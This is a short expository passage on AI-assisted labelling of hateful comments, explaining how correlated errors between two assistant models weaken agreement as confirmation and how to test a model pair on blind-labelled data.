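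Suppose two assistants each call hateful 30% of the comments that most blind annotators would pass. If their judgments were independent, the second would also call hateful 30% of the comments the first had wrongly flagged. With a correlation of 0.56, that share would be 69%. The second assistant would still offer a different reading on the other 31%, so it is worth having. But an annotator would usually be wrong to treat agreement between the two as confirmation.

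A different model helps most when it grades another model's work, when it can check a fact such as whether the writer was quoting someone, or when annotators see its reading beside the first model's. It helps little if it replaces the old assistant, because 30% of annotators may adopt its answer just as readily, or if its developer trained it on labels from the same assisted project. A developer can test a pair of models beforehand by running both on comments that people have labelled blind and counting how often both disagree with the human majority on the same comment. A pair that rarely does so is the better choice to show annotators, provided the weaker model's readings are good enough to take seriously.
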